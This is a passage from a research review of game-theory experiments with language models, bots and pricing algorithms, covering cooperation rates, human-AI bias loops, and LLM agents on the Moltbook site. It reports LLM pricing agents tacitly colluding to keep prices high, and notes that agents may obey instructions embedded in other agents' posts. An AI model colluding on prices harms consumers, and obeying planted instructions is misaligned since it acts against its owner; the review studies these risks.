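| Model | Cooperates after opponent cooperated | Cooperates after opponent defected | Cooperates in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

In the last round, defection can no longer provoke retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and then always defected, whereas 10–20% of people still cooperate at that point. Teo's largest Qwen model kept contributing in the last round of the public goods game, so only some newer models seem to look ahead in this way. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2%) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3%), so an opponent could profit by defecting.

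Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not reason backward from the last round. The numbers fit the second explanation well, so the model may have treated round ten like all the others. A player with the model's average responses would cooperate 57% of the time in any round if about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in the round before.

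The study's most striking contrast is between two groups of models that faced different opponents, which makes it the least reliable. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played both each other and fixed strategies such as "always defect" or "copy the opponent's last move". The nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, once in each set-up. A model that returns cooperation for cooperation will look friendlier against friendlier opponents, so part of the gap may come from the opponents. The same applies to the 30-point difference between Claude Haiku and the larger Claude models. The trends within the GPT Mini and Gemini Flash lines are more reliable because those models all played under the same conditions. The reported numbers of trials are also inconsistent, since the two parts add up to nearly 58,000 but the stated total is 51,906.

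Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's assigned personality, but did not do so at scale. Newer models have since replaced even the latest ones in this comparison.

### The rationality parameter is not a trait

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models in 13 games that each lasted one move. They fitted the choices with a behavioural model that has an average level of reasoning and softmax errors. In that model, a player's softmax precision, β, grows with its level, so players that reason more deeply also make fewer mistakes. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best in most games, though smaller models sometimes matched them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some weaker models but could hurt the performance of stronger ones.

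The fitted levels also changed when the instructions gave the model a personal background. GPT-4o seemed to reason more deeply as a woman than as a man, and Gemma seemed to reason more deeply as a heterosexual person than as a person of another sexual orientation. These models are now outdated, but the result is a problem for the method, because an estimate that changes with a sentence about gender describes the model together with its instructions.

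In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) revisited their own published results, in which they had fitted β (which they write λ) to seven models as a measure of strategic sophistication. They re-examined the raw transcripts of 1,855 games and withdrew much of what they had claimed.

In the bluffing game, each player secretly receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other's claim. The player with the higher claim earns points, a player who catches a bluff earns more, and one who makes a false accusation loses points. The fitted β ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, β was zero for every model with usable answers.

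A player with a β of zero would pick at random, but these models cooperated about 90% of the time. The utilities used in the fit probably favoured defection in most rounds. A fit that doesn't allow negative values of β can't describe a player who keeps choosing the option with lower utility, so its estimate is zero. The zero therefore shows that the assumed utilities were wrong for these players, which is the same problem that arises in reward inference.

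Even in the bluffing game, β was a poor guide. It depends on the units of the payoffs, and a higher sampling temperature can be mistaken for lower rationality. GPT-4o mini had the highest β and bluffed least often. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested predictions on new choices, a fixed bluffing rate for each model did at least as well as every QRE they tried. The β values fitted in one game also did not carry over to the other.

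Some of the original findings came from a programming mistake. The experimenters had capped each answer, including hidden reasoning, at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Kimi K2, a model that reasons at length, often reached the cap before it answered. The software then filled in a move without warning. In the prisoner's dilemma it recorded a defection, which happened in 78% of Kimi K2's moves. The first version of the paper had praised the model for the timing of its defections. The false moves also distorted the ratings of its opponents.

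Here too, the wording of the instructions affected how often GPT-4o mini bluffed. With the original instructions, it bluffed in 8% of the cases where its number was 3 or less. That rose to 67% with a formal description of the same game and 65% with a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 58% to 59% of such cases with all three versions. We can't tell which change was responsible, because the new versions left out the word "bluff" and also displayed the permitted claims in each round. There were also only ten games for each version.

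Together, the audit and Affonso's comparison show how much a game's rules can affect cooperation. In Affonso's comparison, GPT-5 Mini knew that the game would end after ten rounds and cooperated 6.3% of the time. In the audited prisoner's dilemma, where the players exchanged messages and didn't know when the game would end, the combined figures imply that it cooperated in at least a third of its moves. Predicting how a model will behave in a negotiation requires testing it under that negotiation's rules.

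### Whether models overrate people

An assistant also needs an accurate picture of the people it deals with. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared models' predictions with a large record of human decisions. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models all predicted choices that were closer to maximising expected value than people's real ones. People make a similar mistake about each other, and when the models inferred what someone wanted from their choices, their answers agreed closely with those of human judges. An assistant with this bias would put too much weight on the tired car buyer's clicks, as a friend might.

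Alekseenko and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about models from 2024 and 2025, based on the models' low guesses. This evidence is less direct, because a model may guess low by following the textbook answer, without assessing its opponents. The tendency also had exceptions. Against an audience of game theorists, who guessed 19.0 on average, GPT-4o guessed 20.5 and GPT-4o mini 21.6.

The question is still open for the models of 2026. Zhang and Sarkar had models play against formulas, so their results show how well newer models predict a simulated player, not a person. *BehaviorBench* (2026) is better suited to the question because it has models play the guessing game against recorded human guesses. It notes that most earlier work had models play other models. A model that overestimates how well people reason loses against real guesses, even if its own guess is closer to the equilibrium.

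### Groups of models

Larger groups can develop habits that no test of a single model would reveal. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group comes to agree on a name for something. In each round, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 or more each picked a letter from the same list. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own last few rounds and no information about the wider group. The groups still settled on a single letter, whether they ran on versions of Llama or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

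Some letters won much more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference between them at the start. To see how this can happen, suppose agents with no memories choose A or B equally often, so a developer who tested only first choices would find no bias. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B 60% of the time, while one that said B switches to A only 40% of the time. After a match, both repeat their letter. In a large group, the share of B then rises from 50% to 55% after one round of pairings and passes 90% after eleven rounds.

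The experimenters also added agents that always gave a different letter. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to their letter, though the number needed varied greatly between models. People could use this method to correct a bad convention or to impose one.

Shared resources are a harder test, since the agents' interests conflict. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish the same lake for up to twelve months and can talk between catches. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. If every agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully each time, and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If every agent takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons and then to 40, and the agents catch the last fish in the third month, after a total of 32 tons each.

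Each model's score was the share of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months. Of the 15 models, all but the most powerful failed to sustain it, and the best score was below 54%. Agents did significantly better when the instructions made them consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. These models are long outdated, so their scores are little evidence of how current ones would do. The result about instructions may still apply, because it shows that an agent can know enough to preserve the resource and not use that knowledge without a reminder.

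In a market, agents must also choose among strangers. Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market in which assistants for 100 customers dealt with assistants for 300 businesses. The researchers measured how much value the customers got for their money. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible value, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better product.

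Competing advisers helped the car buyer only because she compared them. An assistant that takes the first acceptable offer is satisficing, even though it could compare ten offers in seconds. If assistants choose this way, sellers will compete on speed instead of quality.

The choice of assistant can also affect which products sell. Affonso cites an experiment by Allouah and colleagues with AI shopping agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire, a fitness tracker, for 45% of purchases and GPT-5.1 chose it for 6%. If most shoppers used the same assistant, a manufacturer could lose most of its customers after an update to that assistant, even if neither the product nor the shoppers' tastes had changed.

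## Experiments with people and machines in the same group

A machine in a group of people can change how they treat each other as well as how they treat the machine. Experimenters measure these effects by comparing groups that differ only in what the machine does or in what the people believe about it.

### Bots that make deliberate mistakes

For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online to play a colouring game. Each group filled a network of 20 positions. Players chose green, orange or purple, could switch at any time, and saw only the colours of their direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone's pay depended on how long it took.

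A group can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose four people stand in a line, have only two colours and have chosen green, orange, orange, green. The two in the middle clash because their colours match. If the second person switches to green, she will clash with the first person instead. The third person is in the same position, and the people at the ends have no reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a poor one, because alternating colours would avoid all clashes.

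Now suppose the first person switches to orange by mistake. This makes things worse at first, because the second person clashes with both her neighbours. But she can now improve by switching to green, and the line becomes orange, green, orange, green, with no clashes.

In most sessions, three bots took the place of three people. Each bot reconsidered its colour every 1.5 seconds, about as often as a person. Some bots always chose the colour that minimised clashes with their neighbours, while others instead picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The experimenters put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least connected positions or random ones. They ran 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of randomness and position, and 30 sessions without bots for comparison. The players didn't know that bots were taking part.

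People on their own solved 20 of the 30 networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots with 10% noise held the best-connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20, with a median time of 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations differed significantly from people on their own. If the nine comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one difference this strong about one time in eight. However, a joint test of all the conditions also found a difference, and in a further experiment with 340 people who knew about the bots, groups took about as long as those who didn't know.

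A bot with 10% noise makes a random pick only once every 15 seconds on average. Bots without noise reduced the number of clashes, but the clashes that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. Bots with 30% noise shortened these harder clashes but caused more clashes overall. Only bots with 10% noise both reduced the number of clashes and shortened the harder ones. They also helped people who had no link to a bot, because well-connected people began to experiment more while those at the edges became steadier.

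Theorists had already suggested that noise can free a group from a poor arrangement, and the experiment confirmed this. But the theory didn't specify how much noise to add or where, and Shirado and Christakis found the answer by trying nine combinations. The bots' noise differs from softmax noise, in which worse mistakes are rarer. A bot picking at random is as likely to choose a colour that clashes with five neighbours as one that clashes with none.

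In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Simon Gächter compared the players to hunters in a stag hunt who are tempted to go after a hare alone. But noise can do harm in a stag hunt, because mistakes disrupt joint stag hunting more easily than they disrupt hare hunting. With the payoffs used earlier and a β of 1, a hunter whose partner is certain to hunt stag wrongly hunts hare 27% of the time. If the partner is certain to hunt hare, she wrongly hunts stag only 5% of the time. The colouring game didn't have this problem because it ended as soon as the players found a solution. In a group that has to keep cooperating, a noisy bot might disrupt the cooperation it had helped to establish.

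Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) later found, in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, that randomness also helps when all the players are programs. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, studied a public goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Their most successful bots intervened in people's choice of partners, using only local knowledge. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% by the end of the game, although it usually declines in such experiments. This fits Kulveit's view that the structure of interactions can matter more than the details of the individual agents.

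### A small bias that grows

The noisy bots improved people's behaviour. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studies how an AI system can pick up a slight human error, amplify it and pass it on to other people.

First, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The bias came mostly from the first quarter of the task and shrank with practice.

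The experimenters then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets of faces as "more sad". A network trained on correct labels was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, so the bias was not inherent to the network. It was larger than people's bias because their answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. To confirm this, the experimenters trained a network on labels that were random except for a slight excess of "more sad", and it labeled every set "more sad".

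Always picking the more likely answer is a good strategy for predicting such labels, just as always guessing left was best in the earlier lamp example. People often choose each answer in proportion to its probability instead, but a network trained for accuracy picks the more likely one, which turns a slight imbalance in the labels into a large one in its predictions.

Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces each. After each judgement, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. In a baseline test after some practice, before they had seen any of the network's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were seeing the network's answers, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had become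 more biased themselves and weren't just copying.

To test whether this would happen without AI, the experimenters ran a second chain in which people took the network's place. These people studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Another group that saw their answers did not become more biased. In other versions, the experimenters told people that the network's answers came from a person, or that a person's answers came from an AI. Each version had 50 participants.

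| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they were | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI's | 33% | 6.4 |
| The network's | A person's | 17% | 3.9 |
| People's | An AI's | 32% | 2.5 |
| People's | A person's | 11% | 0.9 |

People were two to three times as likely to defer when they thought the answers came from an AI, regardless of the actual source. The network's more consistent bias also had a separate effect, since people became more biased even when they thought its answers came from a person.

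The bias went from 53% in the first group to 65% in the network and 61% in the last group. The experimenters did not train a second network on the last group's answers, so this was one pass around the loop. The bias might well rise again in a second network, since those answers were probably noisy too. But people lost much of their bias when they practised without an AI, so the effect of further rounds would depend on how much time they spent with the AI and how long its influence lasted. Glickman and Sharot leave the second question to further research.

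The softmax rule with a default can describe the last group's drift. Suppose these people could tell sad sets from happy ones as well as the first group, who were right 63% of the time. A default of 62% "more sad" then gives the 61.4% of "more sad" answers in the final block. An unbiased default is 50%, so the drift looks as if people had moved their default most of the way towards the network's 65%. This default was fitted after the results were known, but it implies that if people saw the faces for long enough to be right 90% of the time, only 54.6% of their answers would be "more sad".

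The same process can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was going to the right. When they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. When they worked with an algorithm that answered about 25 points too high, their estimates rose by about 2 points. In a longer follow-up with only the biased algorithm, estimates rose by 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's bias. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally. People who try to discount a biased adviser's advice may therefore discount it too little.

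Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, its pictures showed white men 85% of the time. A hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after seeing such pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%. The experimenters measured the change straight afterwards, so it may have been temporary.

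Some influence from machines persists beyond the people first exposed to it. In the experiment described in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, successive generations of players learned to solve a problem from earlier players. In some of these chains, the first generation of learners had machines among its teachers. Three generations later, people in those chains still played more like the machines than people in all-human chains did. They also earned more, so what they passed on was useful. A harmful bias might not persist as well.

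### Machines that adapt to a person

The face-judging network stopped learning before the last group met it. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, by Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), the person and the machine adapt to each other. In three experiments with 20 people each, a participant moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, that the machine chose and the participant couldn't see. The machine had a different cost to minimise:

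c(h, m) = ½m² + h² − hm

For any fixed h, the machine does best to set m equal to h. The machine's cost is lowest when h is zero, but the participant does better with a different h. The experimenters chose the two cost functions so that different ways of adapting should lead to different outcomes. The table gives the outcomes predicted by theory and the costs calculated from the formulas, where lower is better.

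| How the machine adapts | Predicted h and m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps m fixed at −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Follows the cursor almost instantly | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates how the person responds and plans accordingly | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its response rule to lower its own cost | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved m in the direction that lowered its cost, at one of seven speeds. At a speed of zero, m stayed at −0.2, the machine's part of the Nash equilibrium, and the person's best reply was also −0.2. At the highest speed, the machine kept m equal to h, so each movement of the cursor changed both numbers. The person could then find their best point on the line where m equals h, which is 0.2. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses first and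 takes the follower's response into account. Here the person is the leader because the machine responds so quickly. The person gains from leading, and in this game the machine loses nothing.

In the second experiment, the machine built a simple model of the person. It played pairs of rounds with slightly different response rules and measured how much the person's choice changed when the machine's choice changed. It then chose the rule that would be best if the person kept responding in the same way, and repeated the process ten times. But people changed their responses whenever the rule changed. The process should end where each side correctly anticipates the other's response. At that point, the person is better off and the machine's cost has doubled. So modeling a person accurately can leave the machine worse off if the person adapts too.

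The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person. It used a rule of the form m = Lh, tried two slightly different values of L, and moved L in whichever direction lowered its own cost. In theory, L should fall from 1 to 5/11. At that value, the person's best choice is to leave the cursor at zero, which also minimizes the machine's cost. These adjustments led people who were only shortening their own bar to that position, and left them worse off than when the machine followed them.

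These predictions are real forecasts because they came from the cost functions, not from people's behaviour. Most of them held up. People's choices matched the Nash prediction when m was fixed and the Stackelberg prediction at the highest speed, and in the third experiment the machine's final cost was not significantly above its minimum. Others fit less well. In the second experiment, the response rules moved significantly towards the predicted values, but people's and machines' actions did not. In the third, the rule had not fully reached its predicted value. With only 20 people per experiment, not finding a difference is weak evidence that theory and behaviour agree exactly.

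People optimised strikingly well, behaving as if their β were high, with a bar that responded at once and 20 or 40 seconds per round. But they adapted to the current rule without anticipating how their choices would shape the next one. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that limited computational resources may have kept people from reasoning further. The participants also had little information and little reason to try, since they couldn't see what the machine was doing and received two dollars however well they played.

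Other machines first estimate the person's objective, as in reward inference. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a machine that estimated how much each of ten people cared about staying on a moving target as they followed it. The estimate settled within about 15 seconds, and it quickly dropped to a small value when the experimenters told people to be passive. This is useful for a machine that should help more when someone stops trying. However, the instruction changed people's effort, and there is no reason to think it changed how much they would value good tracking.

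### A learned rule for sharing

Machines can also set the rules for how people interact. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used AI to design a rule for dividing a common resource and then tested it on people.

Four players depended on a pool of at most 200 flowers. In each round, a manager offered flowers to the players, who decided how many to keep and returned the rest. The returned flowers grew by 40% and went back into the pool. If everyone returned about 71% of what they received, the pool stayed the same size. Players earned money for the flowers they kept, so each was tempted to keep everything and let the others restock the pool.

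The experimenters first tried rules of the form

offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σc

where R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round and Σc is what all four returned. With w = 1, everyone gets an equal share. A player who returns one flower then adds 1.4 to the pool but gets only 0.35 of that in the next round, so free riding pays. With w = 0, offers are proportional to what players returned. This rewards contributors, but anyone who once returns nothing receives nothing from then on and so can never return anything again.

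To find a better rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played several hundred earlier games. They then used these virtual players to train another network as the manager, to maximise the total number of flowers players kept. 640 new people then played in groups of four for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
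|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (w = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% |
| Learned rule | 65% | about 36% |

Players earned about 150% more under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. However, only slightly more games kept all four players under the learned rule than under the half-and-half rule.

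The learned rule was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a larger offer to bring them back. The researchers reproduced its main feature with a simple formula, w = (R/200)²². With 200 flowers in the pool, a player who returned nothing last round still gets 50. That player gets about 15 when the pool holds 190, about 4 at 180, and almost none at 100. Offers are therefore almost proportional until the pool is nearly full, when they become equal.

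In a second experiment with people, this formula earned players about as much as the learned rule and divided the earnings more equally. Before people tried either rule, simulations with the virtual players had predicted that both would succeed, even though the virtual players' training data contained no games with the formula. A new version of the learned manager, trained on more data, later earned players more than the formula did, but again divided the earnings less equally.

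The virtual players behind the forecasts predict choices from earlier choices. They aren't a model of bounded rationality, because they have no β or level of reasoning and don't represent what people want or why they fall short of it. Their predictions were enough to design a rule that works, but not to find the rule that people liked best. Players preferred the simple formula to the improved manager, and judged it fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the instructions explained how the formula worked but described only the manager's goal.

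People might also learn to exploit the manager. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, each with at least 25 rounds and an uncertain end. Earnings under the improved manager rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell. All participants came from Britain or the United States. Nobody could take flowers without an offer from the manager, and people who share a fishery or a well don't usually face a manager with that much control.

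### A machine as an ordinary member

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups that included a bot, which took part on the same terms as everyone else. The experimenters described the bot either as a person or as an AI. Its strategy was to always cooperate, to cooperate if others did, or to free-ride.

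Contributions followed much the same pattern in every condition, starting at about 40 to 50 tokens and falling to about 30 to 40. Groups that thought the bot was a person gave only a few tokens more. Contributions also fell in groups with the bot that always cooperated, although these groups tended to give slightly more than the others.

In the face-judging experiment, by contrast, the label "AI" roughly doubled the rate at which people gave way. This may be partly because those participants saw each of their partner's answers, whereas players in the public goods game saw only anonymous information about the whole group. If people can't tell which contribution came from the AI, they can't reward, punish or copy the AI. The label might matter more in groups where members can see what each one gives.

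Quantal response equilibrium is consistent with the lack of a label effect, because the label doesn't change anyone's payoffs. But with a fixed β, it predicts that average contributions will stay constant when people play the same game ten times, rather than decline. A modeller can reproduce the decline by letting β rise with experience or by letting people lower their expectations of each other, but the average contributions alone don't show which is right.

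The bots in this experiment followed set strategies. *When Trust Collides* (2025) used a language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 30 people, though they played in pairs rather than groups. After every round, an experimenter told each player the other's choice. The participants also played against rule-based programs and knew which kind of opponent they faced. If they treated the two differently, the reason could be the opponents' moves or what the participants already believed about language models. Those beliefs were probably well formed, since 23 of the 30 used such models almost every day. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to swap the opponents' labels, as Glickman and Sharot did with the faces.

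## Agents and algorithms observed outside the laboratory

Researchers who study real markets and websites usually can't swap a label or replace a partner, as they could in an experiment. If two petrol stations raise their prices together, they may be responding to each other or to the cost of oil. To tell which, researchers need a comparison group, such as stations that face the same costs but have no competitor nearby.

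### How algorithms learn to keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or a low price every day. Both earn 10 if both choose the high price and 6 if both choose the low one. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 12 and the other earns 3. On any single day, each station earns more with the low price whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose it.

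Another outcome is possible when the stations set prices every day. Suppose each station charges the high price if both charged the same price the day before, and the low price otherwise. A station that undercuts earns 12 today but only 6 tomorrow, when both charge the low price, and then prices go back up. It earns 18 over the two days instead of the 20 it would have earned at the high price, so neither station gains by undercutting. Customers pay the high price even though the stations never made an agreement.

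Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether simple programs would find such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, an old method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit from charging price a when the last prices were s. After each period, the program updates one entry:

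new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new set of prices, and the maximum is over the prices a′ that the program could choose next. The learning rate α sets how fast the estimates change, and δ is the weight of the next period's profit relative to this one's.

Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, and the rival station already follows the rule above. Charging the high price forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. A day of low prices followed by high prices forever is worth 6 + 0.95 × 200 = 196, so undercutting once is worth 12 + 0.95 × 196 = 198.2. If the program wrongly rates undercutting at 205, its first attempt lowers the estimate to 204.0. After nine attempts the estimate is below 200, and the program rates the high price above undercutting.

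In reality, the rival is learning too. Both programs start by trying prices at random, then do so less and less often. No theorem guarantees that they will eventually stop changing their strategies, so Calvano and colleagues ran simulations in which two programs each chose among 15 prices, and nearly all the pairs did stop. Their average profits were 70–90% of the way from the one-period Nash equilibrium level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings.

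High prices alone don't prove that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. In the example, two sellers who follow the softmax rule with a β of 0.1 would each have a 44% chance of charging the high price on a single day, because they hardly respond to the difference in profit. Earlier simulations had also found high prices among programs that can't punish undercutting because they have no memory of past prices.

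Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its own price in response, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The initial cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory priced almost competitively. The response to the cut is strong evidence of a learned strategy, since merely careless sellers wouldn't react to a rival's cut.

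The profit gain shrank as competitors were added, from 85% with two programs to 64% with three and 56% with four. Early experiments with people rarely found such behaviour among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later ones did.

The programs learned very slowly. At one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years for a station that changed its price every hour. Prices began to rise much sooner, but few firms would let a program experiment with their prices for long.

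### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the researchers didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing that suggested automation. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

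Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts the software but is assumed to have no other effect on its margin (the gap between its price and its costs). They did this because a station might buy software when its local market is already changing, which could make a simple comparison before and after adoption misleading.

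Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated the rise at 9% for stations with competitors, and at 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would be about 2 cents.

The stations without competitors serve as a comparison group. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, these stations should have gained too. The software therefore probably weakened competition, but the data can't show how. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or may have matched them so quickly that nobody gained by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues could force a price cut and watch the response, but researchers can't do that with a real petrol station. The estimate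 also depends on the assumption about headquarters. If a brand introduced software and a new pricing policy together, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of the policy.

### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models, which don't have to learn pricing from nothing, in a market closely based on the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, but didn't suggest cooperating with the competitor or mention that the competitor was a program.

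Pairs of GPT-4 agents settled well above the Nash price within 300 periods. Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, agents given the first version also knew that lower prices sell more, so mentioning this in the second version changed what the agents emphasised rather than what they knew.

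The free-energy model can describe this as a change in the agents' default. With a β of 1 and a uniform default, the two petrol stations would charge the high price 5% of the time on a single day. If their default were to charge it 90% of the time, they would actually charge it 40% of the time. But if researchers choose the default after seeing the prices, they need to test it separately.

Fish and colleagues noticed that their pricing agents' notes often warned against price wars. They then returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its prices again. The agent set substantially higher prices, so such notes affect what the agents do. It remains unknown what in a model's training produces this caution. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did and to raise them again over several periods,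 much as the Q-learning programs had.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues also report similar results with GPT-5.2 and in auctions. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several products to sell, rather than what to charge, divided the market between them.

How often this happens in practice is still disputed. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), regulators worry that automated systems may keep prices high even if firms never communicate. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a proposal to certify AI agents before they make market decisions and a paper on how fragile their collusion is. Sceptics had good reason to doubt that older pricing programs would collude in practice, because those programs took too long to train and competitors could exploit them.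 Fish and colleagues reply that language models come already trained. They also report that high prices persisted when demand was noisy or unequal and when the firms used different pricing agents.

Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But firms that expect to raise their markups may be more likely to buy pricing software, so the comparison doesn't establish that the software caused the growth. Even a perfect simulation couldn't show how many real markets are affected. Researchers would need to know which firms let a model set their prices and what those firms would have charged otherwise.

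### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post in topical forums, comment and vote. The homepage invites people to watch. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. The paper reproduces a homepage that counted over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, so more than 40% of the registered agents must have had no surviving post.

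*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. The average post in that top 10% therefore received about 260 times as many upvotes as the average post outside it.

Upvotes concentrated on a few posts may reflect herd behaviour, in which agents approve of whatever others have approved of, but they can also arise without copying. If agents see only the top ten posts out of a hundred and upvote each with the same probability, without looking at the existing votes, those ten posts get every upvote. One owner with many accounts could also produce a very uneven result. To find out how much agents copy each other, the site's operators could hide the vote counts from a random half of them.

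*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* also cites a study by Manik, who found that 18.4% of posts contained language encouraging readers to act. This could matter for safety because an agent may treat an instruction in a post as if it came from its owner. However, the figure does not measure whether other agents acted on the posts.

Researchers disagree about what to compare the site with. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) compares the site's network with those of well-studied online platforms. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) argues that such comparisons are not very useful, because agents have different motives and ways of communicating. The target for that study was 10,000 posts, but limits on access reduced the sample to 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. This is about two comments per post, compared with eight in the homepage totals, so the sample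 may not represent the whole site.

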